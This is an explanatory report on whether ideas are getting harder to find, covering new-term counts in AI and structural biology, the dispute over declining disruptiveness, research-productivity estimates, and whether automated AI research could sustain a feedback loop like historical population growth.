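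The timing only partly supports their explanation. After AlexNet, the new-idea rate jumped and then fell, even though keyword concentration, their measure of convergence, did not rise. By that measure, something other than convergence ended the burst. Perhaps researchers need many new names when they first adopt a method, and fewer once they have named its parts.

### How reliable the idea counts are

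The fitted curves are weak evidence for exhaustion. The 2012–2017 cycle has six yearly points and the curve has six adjustable parameters, so it could fit the points closely even if the theory behind it were wrong. The ceiling is also an estimate, because the number of active ideas never settles at it. If growth levelled off more abruptly than an S-curve does, the fit would show a shortfall. The number of active ideas can even be below the fitted curve while still rising.

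A second problem is that the share of new words tends to fall as a body of text grows. Suppose researchers publish the same amount each year, and the number of different nouns grows with the square root of all the text so far. If 1,000 different nouns appear in the first year, the average number of new nouns per year is 200 in years 5 to 9 and 111 in years 17 to 25. The new-idea rate would keep falling even if researchers were as inventive as ever.

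Growth in the number of papers has the opposite effect, because the threshold of ten papers is fixed. A noun that appears in one of every 30,000 papers would be in five papers in a year with 150,000 papers and in ten in a year with 300,000, so it would become a "new idea" even though its share of papers had not changed. A surge of publications after a breakthrough could raise the new-idea rate, and slower growth afterwards could lower it. AI's growing lead over other fields could have the same cause, since AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

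The Gini coefficient can also change with the number of papers. In a small sample, many rare keywords appear once and so look equally popular, while a larger sample reveals differences between them.

To test for these effects, one could shuffle the publication years among the papers, keep the number in each year the same, and repeat the counts. Any pattern that remained would come from the size of the literature alone. Growth in the amount of text alone would probably not produce jumps in 2012 and 2017, but a surge in papers might.

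The counts for the latest years are the least certain. An idea is stable only if it also appears often enough in the following year, so 2024 is the last year that the rule can classify, and that classification depends on the 2025 papers that OpenAlex had listed by December 2025. Papers often take time to be listed, and any that were missing would make some ideas from 2024 look unstable. This would lower the count in the years for which Lu and colleagues report an early downturn.

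Language models may also have changed how researchers write. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites an estimate that AI use in writing was highest in computer science, at up to 17.5%. If language models tend to use familiar words, the number of new nouns could fall without any change in the research.

As robustness checks, Lu and colleagues extracted nouns with a second program, replaced single nouns with noun phrases, and recalculated the keyword Gini with 5 and 15 words per paper instead of 10. They also measured researchers' status by citations as well as publications, and checked 100 authors by hand to see whether the catalogue had mixed up people with the same name. The results held up. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on one program or one definition, but none of the checks holds the size of the literature constant, reduces the number of parameters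 or deals with the missing following year.

Checks of this kind cannot add more breakthroughs. The claim that stronger breakthroughs are exhausted faster rests on AlexNet, the Transformer and the unfinished cycle of large language models. Only the first two cycles are complete enough to compare, and one of them would probably have had a larger shortfall than the other even if strength had no effect. Lu and colleagues also do not measure a breakthrough's strength separately. They rely on each design being more capable than the last, so they cannot separate the effect of strength from that of anything else that increased over time, such as the size of the field.

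### Cryo-EM and AlphaFold

Lu and colleagues tested whether the cycle is limited to computer science, where companies employ many of the researchers, by applying the same rules to structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, had two major advances in that period. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which images frozen samples, reached near-atomic detail in the 2010s. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, came later.

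The new-idea rate rose and fell twice. The first and larger rise came with cryo-EM, and the rate was already falling when the journal *Nature Methods* named cryo-EM its method of the year in late 2015. The second rise began around the end of 2018, when AlphaFold first entered an international prediction contest. Cryo-EM grew out of academic work on instruments, so this pattern of rise and fall doesn't seem to require a dominant company.

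The replication is better evidence that new terms come in bursts than that breakthroughs cause those bursts. Lu and colleagues report data on new and active ideas for structural biology, but not on keyword concentration or movement between fields. Cryo-EM had also been in development since the 1970s and had no single founding paper, which leaves some freedom in matching it to a rise in the data. The rate of new ideas began to rise a third time in 2024 with no agreed explanation, though Lu and colleagues speculate that generative AI was responsible. If the rate can rise without an identifiable breakthrough, some of the earlier matches could be coincidences.

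After AlphaFold, the number of active ideas increased much more than the number of new ones. Lu and colleagues think this is because AlphaFold solved structures that researchers had long been unable to solve, which revived old topics. A breakthrough can therefore give a field more usable ideas without introducing many new ones.

### Disruptive papers

Citations offer another way to measure whether research is taking new directions. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) studied about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They used the CD index, which counts a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it but not the papers it built on, because it seems to have replaced them. If later researchers cite both, the paper counts as consolidating earlier work.

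The index takes the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, subtracts the number that cite both it and at least one of its sources, and divides by the total, which includes papers that cite only the sources. It runs from −1, fully consolidating, to 1, fully disruptive. Here are two imaginary papers, each with ten later papers in the five years after publication:

| Later papers that cite | Paper A | Paper B |
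|---|---|---|
| Only the new paper | 6 | 2 |
| The new paper and its sources | 2 | 6 |
| Only the sources | 2 | 2 |
| CD index | (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4 | (2 − 6) / 10 = −0.4 |

An important paper can have a low score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure both contributed to Nobel Prizes. The DNA paper scores 0.62, because it displaced earlier models, while Kohn and Sham's scores −0.22, because it made existing theorems more useful.

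Average disruptiveness fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 for papers in the physical sciences, and from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010 for patents in computers and communications. The number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant, but most of the additional papers were less disruptive, which lowered the average. In the growth equation, this looks more like a fall in output per researcher than a fall in the number of breakthroughs per year.

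Park and colleagues also found that the wording of titles became less varied. In the titles of technology papers, the ratio of different words to total words fell by 88% between 1945 and 2010. This ratio has the same weakness as the noun counts, since it tends to fall as the amount of text increases.

Their data show a decline that was steepest in the early decades, not a rise and fall after particular breakthroughs. The series ends two years before AlexNet. The decline is evidence for a long-run change in how science works, which could have started for reasons unrelated to any general-purpose technology.

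### The dispute over missing references

If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing its sources, so the paper's CD index is exactly 1 once anyone cites it. Suppose every correctly recorded paper scores 0, and references are missing for 30% of the entries from 1945 but only 4% of those from 2010. The average then falls from 0.30 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, even though papers have not become less disruptive.

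Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that dataset errors explain most of the measured decline. The 2023 study's averages included 972,161 papers with a score of 1, about 4% of the total, but a bug in plotting software left them out of a chart. Excluding scores of 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced the decline for patents. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

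The critique is especially relevant to AI because Holst and colleagues repeated the test on 1.7 million computer-science papers from 1970 to 2010, and the decline again vanished when they removed the papers with a score of 1. However, removing every such paper also discards any that really did displace their sources.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' main database was poor. Its share of entries without references was almost three times that of their own database, and its entries included millions of editorials, letters and books, 456 of them *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in Park, Leahey and Funk's database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45. They add that some papers legitimately have no references because they opened a new subject.

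The most informative comparison uses the critics' own regression, which estimates the change over time with and without a control for missing references. In Holst and colleagues' results, the control reduces the decline from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents. When Park and colleagues apply the same control to their own data, the decline is still 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They point out that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

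Both sets of results show a statistically significant decline, but a much smaller one than the original averages suggested. The two sides also now describe the decline more similarly. The critique's title used to refer to dataset artefacts as "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but its new title presents them as a partial cause. The reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2026), repeats the new title in its own, *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption*. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026.

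*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 other studies, the large majority of which also report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors. Many of the studies use the same few databases and closely related indexes, so they could share the same errors. Studies that don't use citations are therefore more valuable as confirmation. Bowen and colleagues, for example, analysed the wording of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

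### Disruption in AI research

Singh and colleagues followed 175 fields from 1986 to 2018 and found that papers became less disruptive as a field matured. Of the findings from citation data, this is the closest match to the rise and fall that Lu and colleagues describe. Cao and Cai report that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020 in nearly all branches of AI, but Macher and colleagues found that highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology.

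Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, as deep learning took over, but this evidence may rest on a misreading. The list quotes the phrase "startling upward trends" as a description of disruptiveness. In the abstract of the study, *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024), the phrase describes the variety of institutions that AI authors work at, and the abstract reports no rise in disruptiveness. Such a rise would count against the idea that the AlexNet burst soon ended.

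Citation data also arrive too late to settle what happened after the latest breakthroughs. The usual version of the index uses citations from the five years after a paper is published, so by the end of 2025 it could cover papers only up to 2020, two years before the large language model cycle began.

### New terms and technical progress

AI improved quickly during years when, according to Lu and colleagues, the rate of new ideas in the field was falling. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Baily and colleagues report, the cost of training a comparable model fell 64-fold in four years. The decline in new ideas therefore did not prevent fast progress, at least for several years.

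Engineers can improve a system a great deal by training it on better data, adjusting its design or running it more efficiently, and they can describe all of this in existing terms.

Researchers also often name new ideas with existing words. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before 2017. Each had very likely already appeared in ten computer-science papers in two consecutive years, in which case the rules could not count either as new when the Transformer made it central to AI. Counting noun phrases helps, because a phrase such as "attention mechanism" can be new even when the words in it are not.

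AlphaFold is the clearest example of technical progress without much new vocabulary. It gave biologists reliable structures for almost any protein sequence, greatly expanding what they could do, but new ideas rose much less than they had after cryo-EM. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how many researchers changed their methods. Cryo-EM altered laboratory practice across the whole field, while AlphaFold at first influenced mainly computational researchers. If they are right, the rate of new ideas depends on how widely researchers adopt a method as well as how far it advances the science.

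Rapid progress can make individual ideas fade sooner. Lu and colleagues show that the AlexNet and Transformer papers' shares of citations peaked and then fell, and they treat this as part of the exhaustion. Trišović finds that the use of 62 language models as research tools also rose and then fell. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. The data can't establish why, but Trišović suggests that scientists were switching to better models. If so, use of the newer models peaked sooner because their successors arrived faster.

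None of this refutes Lu and colleagues' main worry, that convergence leaves too little variety for the next breakthrough. They accept that concentrating on a winning approach can improve it efficiently. But neural networks were a minority interest for decades before AlexNet. AI could keep improving quickly for years while today's minority approaches disappeared, and the damage would show up only when the current approach stopped yielding gains and researchers had nothing to replace it with.

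## Depletion of easy ideas as a cause of slowdown

A field can run short of good ideas even if its researchers never converge on one approach. They tend to pursue the easiest and most promising ideas first. The remaining ideas are harder to develop or offer smaller gains, so each improvement takes more effort than the one before.

Suppose engineers know of four ways to improve a machine, each of which would cut its running costs by 5%. The easiest would take one engineer a year, and the others two, four and eight years. A team of four would finish the first in three months, the second in six months, the third in a year and the last in two years. Progress would slow to an eighth of its initial pace, even though the engineers were just as able. To keep making one improvement every three months, the company would have to double the team for each new improvement.

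### Fishing out in the growth equation

In the growth equation, depletion is part of the exponent 1 − β, which governs how the current level of a technology affects further progress. Jones pointed out in 1995 that this effect can be positive or negative. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier, as the microscope did in biology, or they can leave fewer to make. He called it "fishing out" when the second effect is stronger, which means β is above 1.

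Economists use the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" more broadly, for any β above 0. If a team raises a machine's output from 100 parts an hour to 110 in a year, then with β = 2 the same team would add only 5 parts a year once the machine made 200. With β = 0.5 it would add about 14, which is a larger increase, but the growth rate would still fall from 10% to 7%. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator on Bloom and colleagues' work asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark affects whether ideas count as harder to find when β is between 0 and 1, but it doesn't affect a forecast, because the team's growth rate falls by the same amount either way.

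### Kortum's search model

The equation doesn't explain why progress gets harder, but Samuel Kortum proposed a mechanism in 1997. He treated research as a search in which each attempt yields a technique whose efficiency is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Researchers adopt a new technique only if it beats the best one they have. As their best technique improves, fewer attempts beat it, so progress gets harder even though research never uses up the possibilities.

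Suppose the chance that an attempt yields an efficiency above x is 1 in x². If the best existing technique has an efficiency of 10, beating it takes 100 attempts on average, and the new technique will be, on average, twice as efficient. At an efficiency of 20, the next improvement takes 400 attempts, and at 40 it takes 1,600. Each doubling of efficiency quadruples the number of attempts needed for the next improvement, which corresponds to β = 2 and λ = 1 in the growth equation.

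The frequency of improvements doesn't depend on these particular odds. Any of N attempts is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1 in N. A laboratory that makes 100 attempts a year can expect about five records in its first year, 0.7 in its second and 0.1 in its tenth, even if its effort and skill stay the same. To keep setting records at a steady rate, it would have to increase its total number of attempts to date by a fixed percentage every year. Kortum used this result to explain why US patenting had stayed roughly level for decades while the number of researchers rose steeply.

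How much each record adds depends on the odds. Suppose instead that one attempt in 10 beats an efficiency of 1, one in 100 beats 2 and one in 1,000 beats 3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds only one unit of efficiency, a gain of 100% the first time, 50% the second and 33% the third. Percentage growth would slow even if research effort kept growing at a constant rate. If there were a physical ceiling on efficiency, progress would eventually stop. Researchers can't easily tell which case they are in, because they know only the techniques they have already tried.

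### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

Research budgets rise partly because pay rises. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average pay of a highly skilled worker. If companies spend $10 billion and that average is $100,000, the research effort counts as 100,000 researchers, even if much of the money was spent on equipment.

They studied single products because figures for the whole economy can mislead. An economy that makes more kinds of products every year may spread its growing research workforce over all of them, leaving the number of researchers per product unchanged. Total research effort would then rise without faster growth, even though researchers were as good as ever at improving any one product.

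For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers. Transistor density grew by roughly 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold while that growth rate held steady, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The fall is 8-fold on the narrowest definition of chip research, 26-fold on a broader one, and 347-fold for Intel alone, which was still a small company in 1971. If progress is measured by total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry instead, the fall is between 5-fold and 13-fold.

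*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. The productivity of that research fell 52-fold, because growth in corn yields also slowed by more than half. When the count includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn but rose slightly for cotton.

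For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the years of life saved through falling death rates from a disease and compares them with the number of scientific publications about it. By this measure, research productivity for breast cancer fell 8-fold, or 23-fold when counting only publications on clinical trials. For cancer as a whole, productivity rose until the mid-1980s before falling. Drug companies' research effort increased 9-fold after 1970, while the number of new drugs that regulators approved each year showed little trend. Their research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

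Research productivity in the US economy as a whole fell by about 5.1% a year between 1930 and 2015, halving roughly every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

### How β differs between fields

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chips improved so quickly. Density doubled more than 20 times, so an 18-fold increase in research effort is only about 14% more researchers per doubling. Dividing the 6.8% annual fall in research productivity by the 35% annual growth in density gives a β of about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while technology improved by only about 1.5% a year, so β is slightly above 3.

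The table uses more cautious estimates from the appendix. More people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less able than before, and average graduate pay may have risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations with skilled pay rising one percentage point a year faster. The last column gives 2^β, which is how many times as much research effort a field needs to maintain its growth rate after its technology has doubled.

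| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Semiconductor total factor productivity, 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
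| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |

The appendix gives no β for new drugs because it measures them by number of approvals rather than percentage growth. But approvals per researcher fell while knowledge of drugs accumulated, which implies a β above 1 under the growth equation.

These estimates assume that λ = 1. If λ were 0.5, the same chip data would give β = 0.1. The data establish the ratio r = λ/β better than either number alone. This ratio is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. The comparison also depends on the units used to measure progress. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, measuring progress by usefulness would double β and halve r.

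The historical evidence therefore points to acceleration or slowdown under full automation depending on which field AI software resembles. Feedback from better AI to more research would outpace the depletion of easy ideas if returns to research resemble those in chips, but would fall far short if they resemble those in corn breeding.

Bloom and colleagues argue that an error of constant size in measuring progress would not explain the decline in research productivity. Research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of their data, so true growth rates would have had to double as often for research productivity to hold steady. At that pace, an economy that grew by 1% in 1950 would have been growing by about 16% a year by 2000.

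The choice of fields is harder to defend. Chips, crops and common diseases have long records because they are established areas of research. Newer fields, where research productivity might still be rising as it once did for cancer, are mostly missing from the sample.

### Rising returns to research spending

Companies have increased their research, which is surprising if research has become so much less productive. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) investigates this puzzle using confidential census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It compares factories in the same industry whose owners spent different amounts on research. Spending 10% more on research was associated with about 0.10% higher productivity the following year in 1977–91, and 0.19% in 2008–18.

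They also estimated how much revenue an extra dollar of accumulated research brings in each year. Assuming that research loses 15% of its value annually, they found that this rose from 8.8 cents to 23.5 cents. Companies would normally respond to such high returns by investing until the returns fell. Interest rates and taxes on research had both declined, so neither explains why this didn't happen.

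Ando and colleagues conclude by elimination that research now becomes obsolete sooner. They also found that companies spend less on research when their rivals spend more, and that this effect has strengthened. They estimate from this effect that obsolescence rose from about 12% to 32% a year. Visicalc, an early spreadsheet program, for example, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. One of them, Lotus, took over the market after 1983. If companies direct more of their research at replacing one another's products, each can earn a high return while the economy gains little. The returns may not have risen at all once obsolescence is subtracted.

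These results are compatible with falling research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. Ando and colleagues measure the effect of a percentage increase in research spending. A 10% increase means 10 more researchers at a company with 100 and 180 more at a company with 1,800, so the effect per percentage point can double while the effect per researcher falls.

The comparison between companies also misses anything that makes research harder for all of them equally. If every company needed twice as many researchers for the same gain, those that spent more would still be ahead by the same percentage. Ando and colleagues accept that narrow fields can run out of ideas, and give the number of transistors on a chip as an example.

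### Whether growth has become harder to find instead

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, looked for a decline common to all companies. They tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and studied the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. On average, firms obtained more patents per unit of research input over time. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But after allowing for patents, the average firm's growth fell. An earlier version of the paper (2025) also reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents.

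If they are right, something outside research is holding growth back. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several possible causes in an article for the Economic Innovation Group. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to other firms, slower growth in the labour force may have reduced the number of start-ups, and large firms may use political connections to keep out competitors. An essay in Asterisk proposes that ideas have become harder to sell.

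Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, though. Firms can split one invention into more patents or patent things they wouldn't have patented before. The steady link between patents and productivity is evidence that patents are still useful to their owners. But firms also depend on ideas from universities, suppliers and other industries, which aren't included in their own patent counts. If those outside ideas became rarer or less useful, growth would fall at all firms, including those that patented as much as before. Fort and colleagues found this pattern, so their results don't rule out depletion.

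Goldschlag and Ozimek warn that millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom if ideas were never the main constraint. But slow adoption by other firms would do little to slow progress in AI software itself, because an AI company that does research with its own models doesn't have to wait for those firms to adopt its ideas.

### Recombinant growth

In Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory of recombinant growth, new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, so each invention increases the number of possible new ideas. This challenges the view that researchers gradually use up a fixed pool. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who conceived of a domestic lighting network by combining the light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. Each new idea adds more possible pairs than the last one did.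 Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950.

Most of these pairs are useless, and someone has to find the useful ones. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to develop ideas into something usable would ultimately limit growth, since there would always be more ideas than they could process. A 2001 study by Lee Fleming, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that inventions with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

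Recombination can sustain progress even when excellent techniques are very rare. In the earlier example, ten times as many attempts added one unit of efficiency. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n recipes, so ten more ingredients multiply the number of recipes by about 1,000. If researchers could test all of them, every ten added ingredients would raise efficiency by about three units. Efficiency would then rise linearly with the number of ingredients. Charles Jones published a result of this kind in 2023.

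A hundred ingredients can be combined into more than 10^30 recipes, far too many to test, so researchers have to guess which are promising. Their guesses can become less reliable even as the possibilities multiply. Weitzman's theory is therefore an argument against running out of ideas altogether, but the research effort needed to find the next good one, which Bloom and colleagues studied, can still rise as the number of possible ideas grows.

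### How a new technology refills the pool

Inventors can combine a new general-purpose technology with everything they already have. It can also make previously impractical ideas worth trying. Kortum's model shows how this could cause a burst of invention followed by a slowdown.

In the search described earlier, the best technique has an efficiency of 40 and the next improvement takes 1,600 attempts. Suppose a new technology makes every newly tried technique five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. A technique that would have scored just above 8 now beats 40, and one attempt in 64 reaches that level. Improvements come 25 times as often at first, but each one raises the efficiency that the next must beat. When the best technique reaches 200, the next improvement again takes 1,600 attempts. If effort hasn't changed, growth is back at its old rate after a fivefold gain in efficiency.

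The burst lasts longer if the new technology keeps improving, as general-purpose technologies do by definition. Each improvement makes another set of techniques worth trying. Steam engines had several such improvements, decades apart. In this model, the length of a burst depends on how large the improvements are and how often they come, so the length of an earlier technology's burst is a poor guide to the next one's.

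Some evidence from biology suggests that the supply of easy ideas can be refilled. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hill and Stein, which found that after AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unavailable, relative to those whose structures biologists already knew. Depletion alone can only make research less productive, so it cannot explain the recovery in drug research after 2007 or the rise in cancer research productivity until the mid-1980s.

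A 2025 analysis by Edward Podolski of RMIT, an Australian university, covered the text of more than 11 million US patents from 1969 to 2024. Its index of highly novel patents on neural networks and machine learning peaked between 2015 and 2018 and then returned to its earlier level, as expected if easy ideas were running out. But as with the counts of new nouns, AI kept improving quickly after the index fell.

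### Telling depletion from worse research or weaker incentives

In a column for VoxEU, Bloom and colleagues concede that explaining why new ideas take more research effort is harder than showing that they do. Besides the depletion of easy ideas, research productivity could fall because researchers became less able or had weaker reasons to attempt difficult projects. The cause matters for automated research because an AI system that takes over a depleted field starts with the same remaining ideas as its human predecessors, but would not necessarily have their training or career incentives.

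If depletion is responsible, difficulty should depend on how far a technology has advanced, regardless of the date. A general fall in the quality of research should affect old and new fields at about the same time. The large differences in β therefore count against a general fall as the main cause, since chip companies and seed companies draw many of their researchers from the same universities. The pay adjustment, which gives a rough idea of how much lower ability could explain, reduces the annual decline for the whole economy only from 5.1% to 4.1%.

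Incentives are harder to rule out because they also differ between fields. Podolski argues that breakthroughs often come from companies whose managers are free to take risks, and that tighter supervision by boards and investors may have discouraged such breakthroughs. Competition could have a similar effect. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals overtake a successful company sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may prefer small, safe improvements because a breakthrough would not keep them ahead for long. The average innovation would then add less progress, even though large advances were as available as before.

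Offering a large prize for a difficult result would be one way to test whether weak incentives caused the slowdown. If companies had been avoiding such projects, the prize should produce more breakthroughs at roughly the old cost per breakthrough. If the field's easy ideas have run out, the prize should mostly raise spending. In drug research, analysts could also separate the cost of finding a promising molecule from the cost of getting it approved, because stricter regulation raises only the second.

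Duplicated research leaves different evidence than depletion does. Bloom and colleagues mention a suggestion by Akcigit and Liu that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. If so, research productivity should improve when companies share their failures, even though sharing would not make the remaining good molecules any more common.

An ideal test of whether easy ideas run out would give the same researchers the same resources and incentives at successive stages of a field's development. Economists can't hold people's abilities and motives fixed for forty years. An AI company could come closer by keeping a copy of one system and having it try to improve each new generation of software with the same computing budget. If its gains shrank as the software got better, declining ability or motivation could not be the reason.

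## Past feedback from progress to research effort

In most industries economists have studied, research effort depended mainly on things outside the technology, such as population growth, schooling and budgets. Better corn hybrids, for example, raised farmers' yields but did not help train more plant breeders.

The main reply to the argument from past slowdowns is that automated AI research could differ, because better software would let a company run more or better automated researchers almost at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's.

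Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably contribute to their own improvement. In two past cases of feedback from progress to research, world population growth sped up for thousands of years and then slowed, while computer chips improved quickly but at a steady rate.

### Population and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combined two older theories. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until the land can barely feed everyone, so better technology increases the population rather than income per person. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that more people means more potential inventors. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everyone can share them because an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it.

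In Kremer's model, output is A × p^α, where p is population and the amount of land is fixed. With α at about two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Population then grows at

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate is therefore proportional to population. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years, so the model must fail at some point.

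The table uses Kremer's population data. The last column would be constant if growth were exactly proportional to population.

| Period beginning | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
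| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

Population rose more than a thousandfold, but the last column varies by a factor of only about three. These dates leave out some bad periods. World population did not grow in the thirteenth century, the time of the Mongol invasions, and it shrank in the fourteenth, the century of the Black Death.

Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of land area, which Kremer uses as a stand-in for initial population. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the Flinders Islanders had died out. If population made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and soil. Kremer's model,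 set to match the Old World, predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, compared with an estimated 0.36.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that growth accelerates in jumps. In the May 2000 version, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is still approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, though this forecast rests on very few jumps. Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, while the best smooth curve of Kremer's type had an error of 10%.

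Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a smooth curve but added random shocks, which can delay or speed up growth for centuries. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman found that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, but treats it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

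In standard growth theory, growth is steady only when some input grows at a rate set outside the model. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account, gives an example of growth accelerating when investment drives every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, the larger output allows four times as much investment, which triples every input and raises output ninefold, to 36.

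### Why the population loop weakened

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated 2,000 years of population data and predicted, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Kremer's full model explains the change. Populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improved faster than that, income per person began to rise. Extra income helps more children survive when incomes are low, but families have fewer children when incomes are high, partly because parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising them and partly because they invest more in education. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people.

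Growth in world output also sped up and then slowed, a little later. According to Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling of output that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years. The following doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that even longer. In the United States, long one of the most advanced economies, output per person has grown at a fairly steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

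Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, argues that the same theory can explain both the long acceleration of growth and its end. Steady growth needs a growing population, as in Jones's model, but acceleration needs a population that grows faster as output rises, and the human population no longer does. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Davidson's later work, in which AI systems replace people, so that more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

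The history of population gives the reply some support. The loop broke because people had fewer children as they got richer, and AI would replace that link, since the number of AI systems doesn't fall when companies get richer. But the break was unrelated to the supply of ideas, so high returns to research would not have prevented it. An AI company could similarly weaken its own loop by using efficiency gains to serve more customers or train larger models instead of running more automated researchers.

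### Doubts about the long-run record

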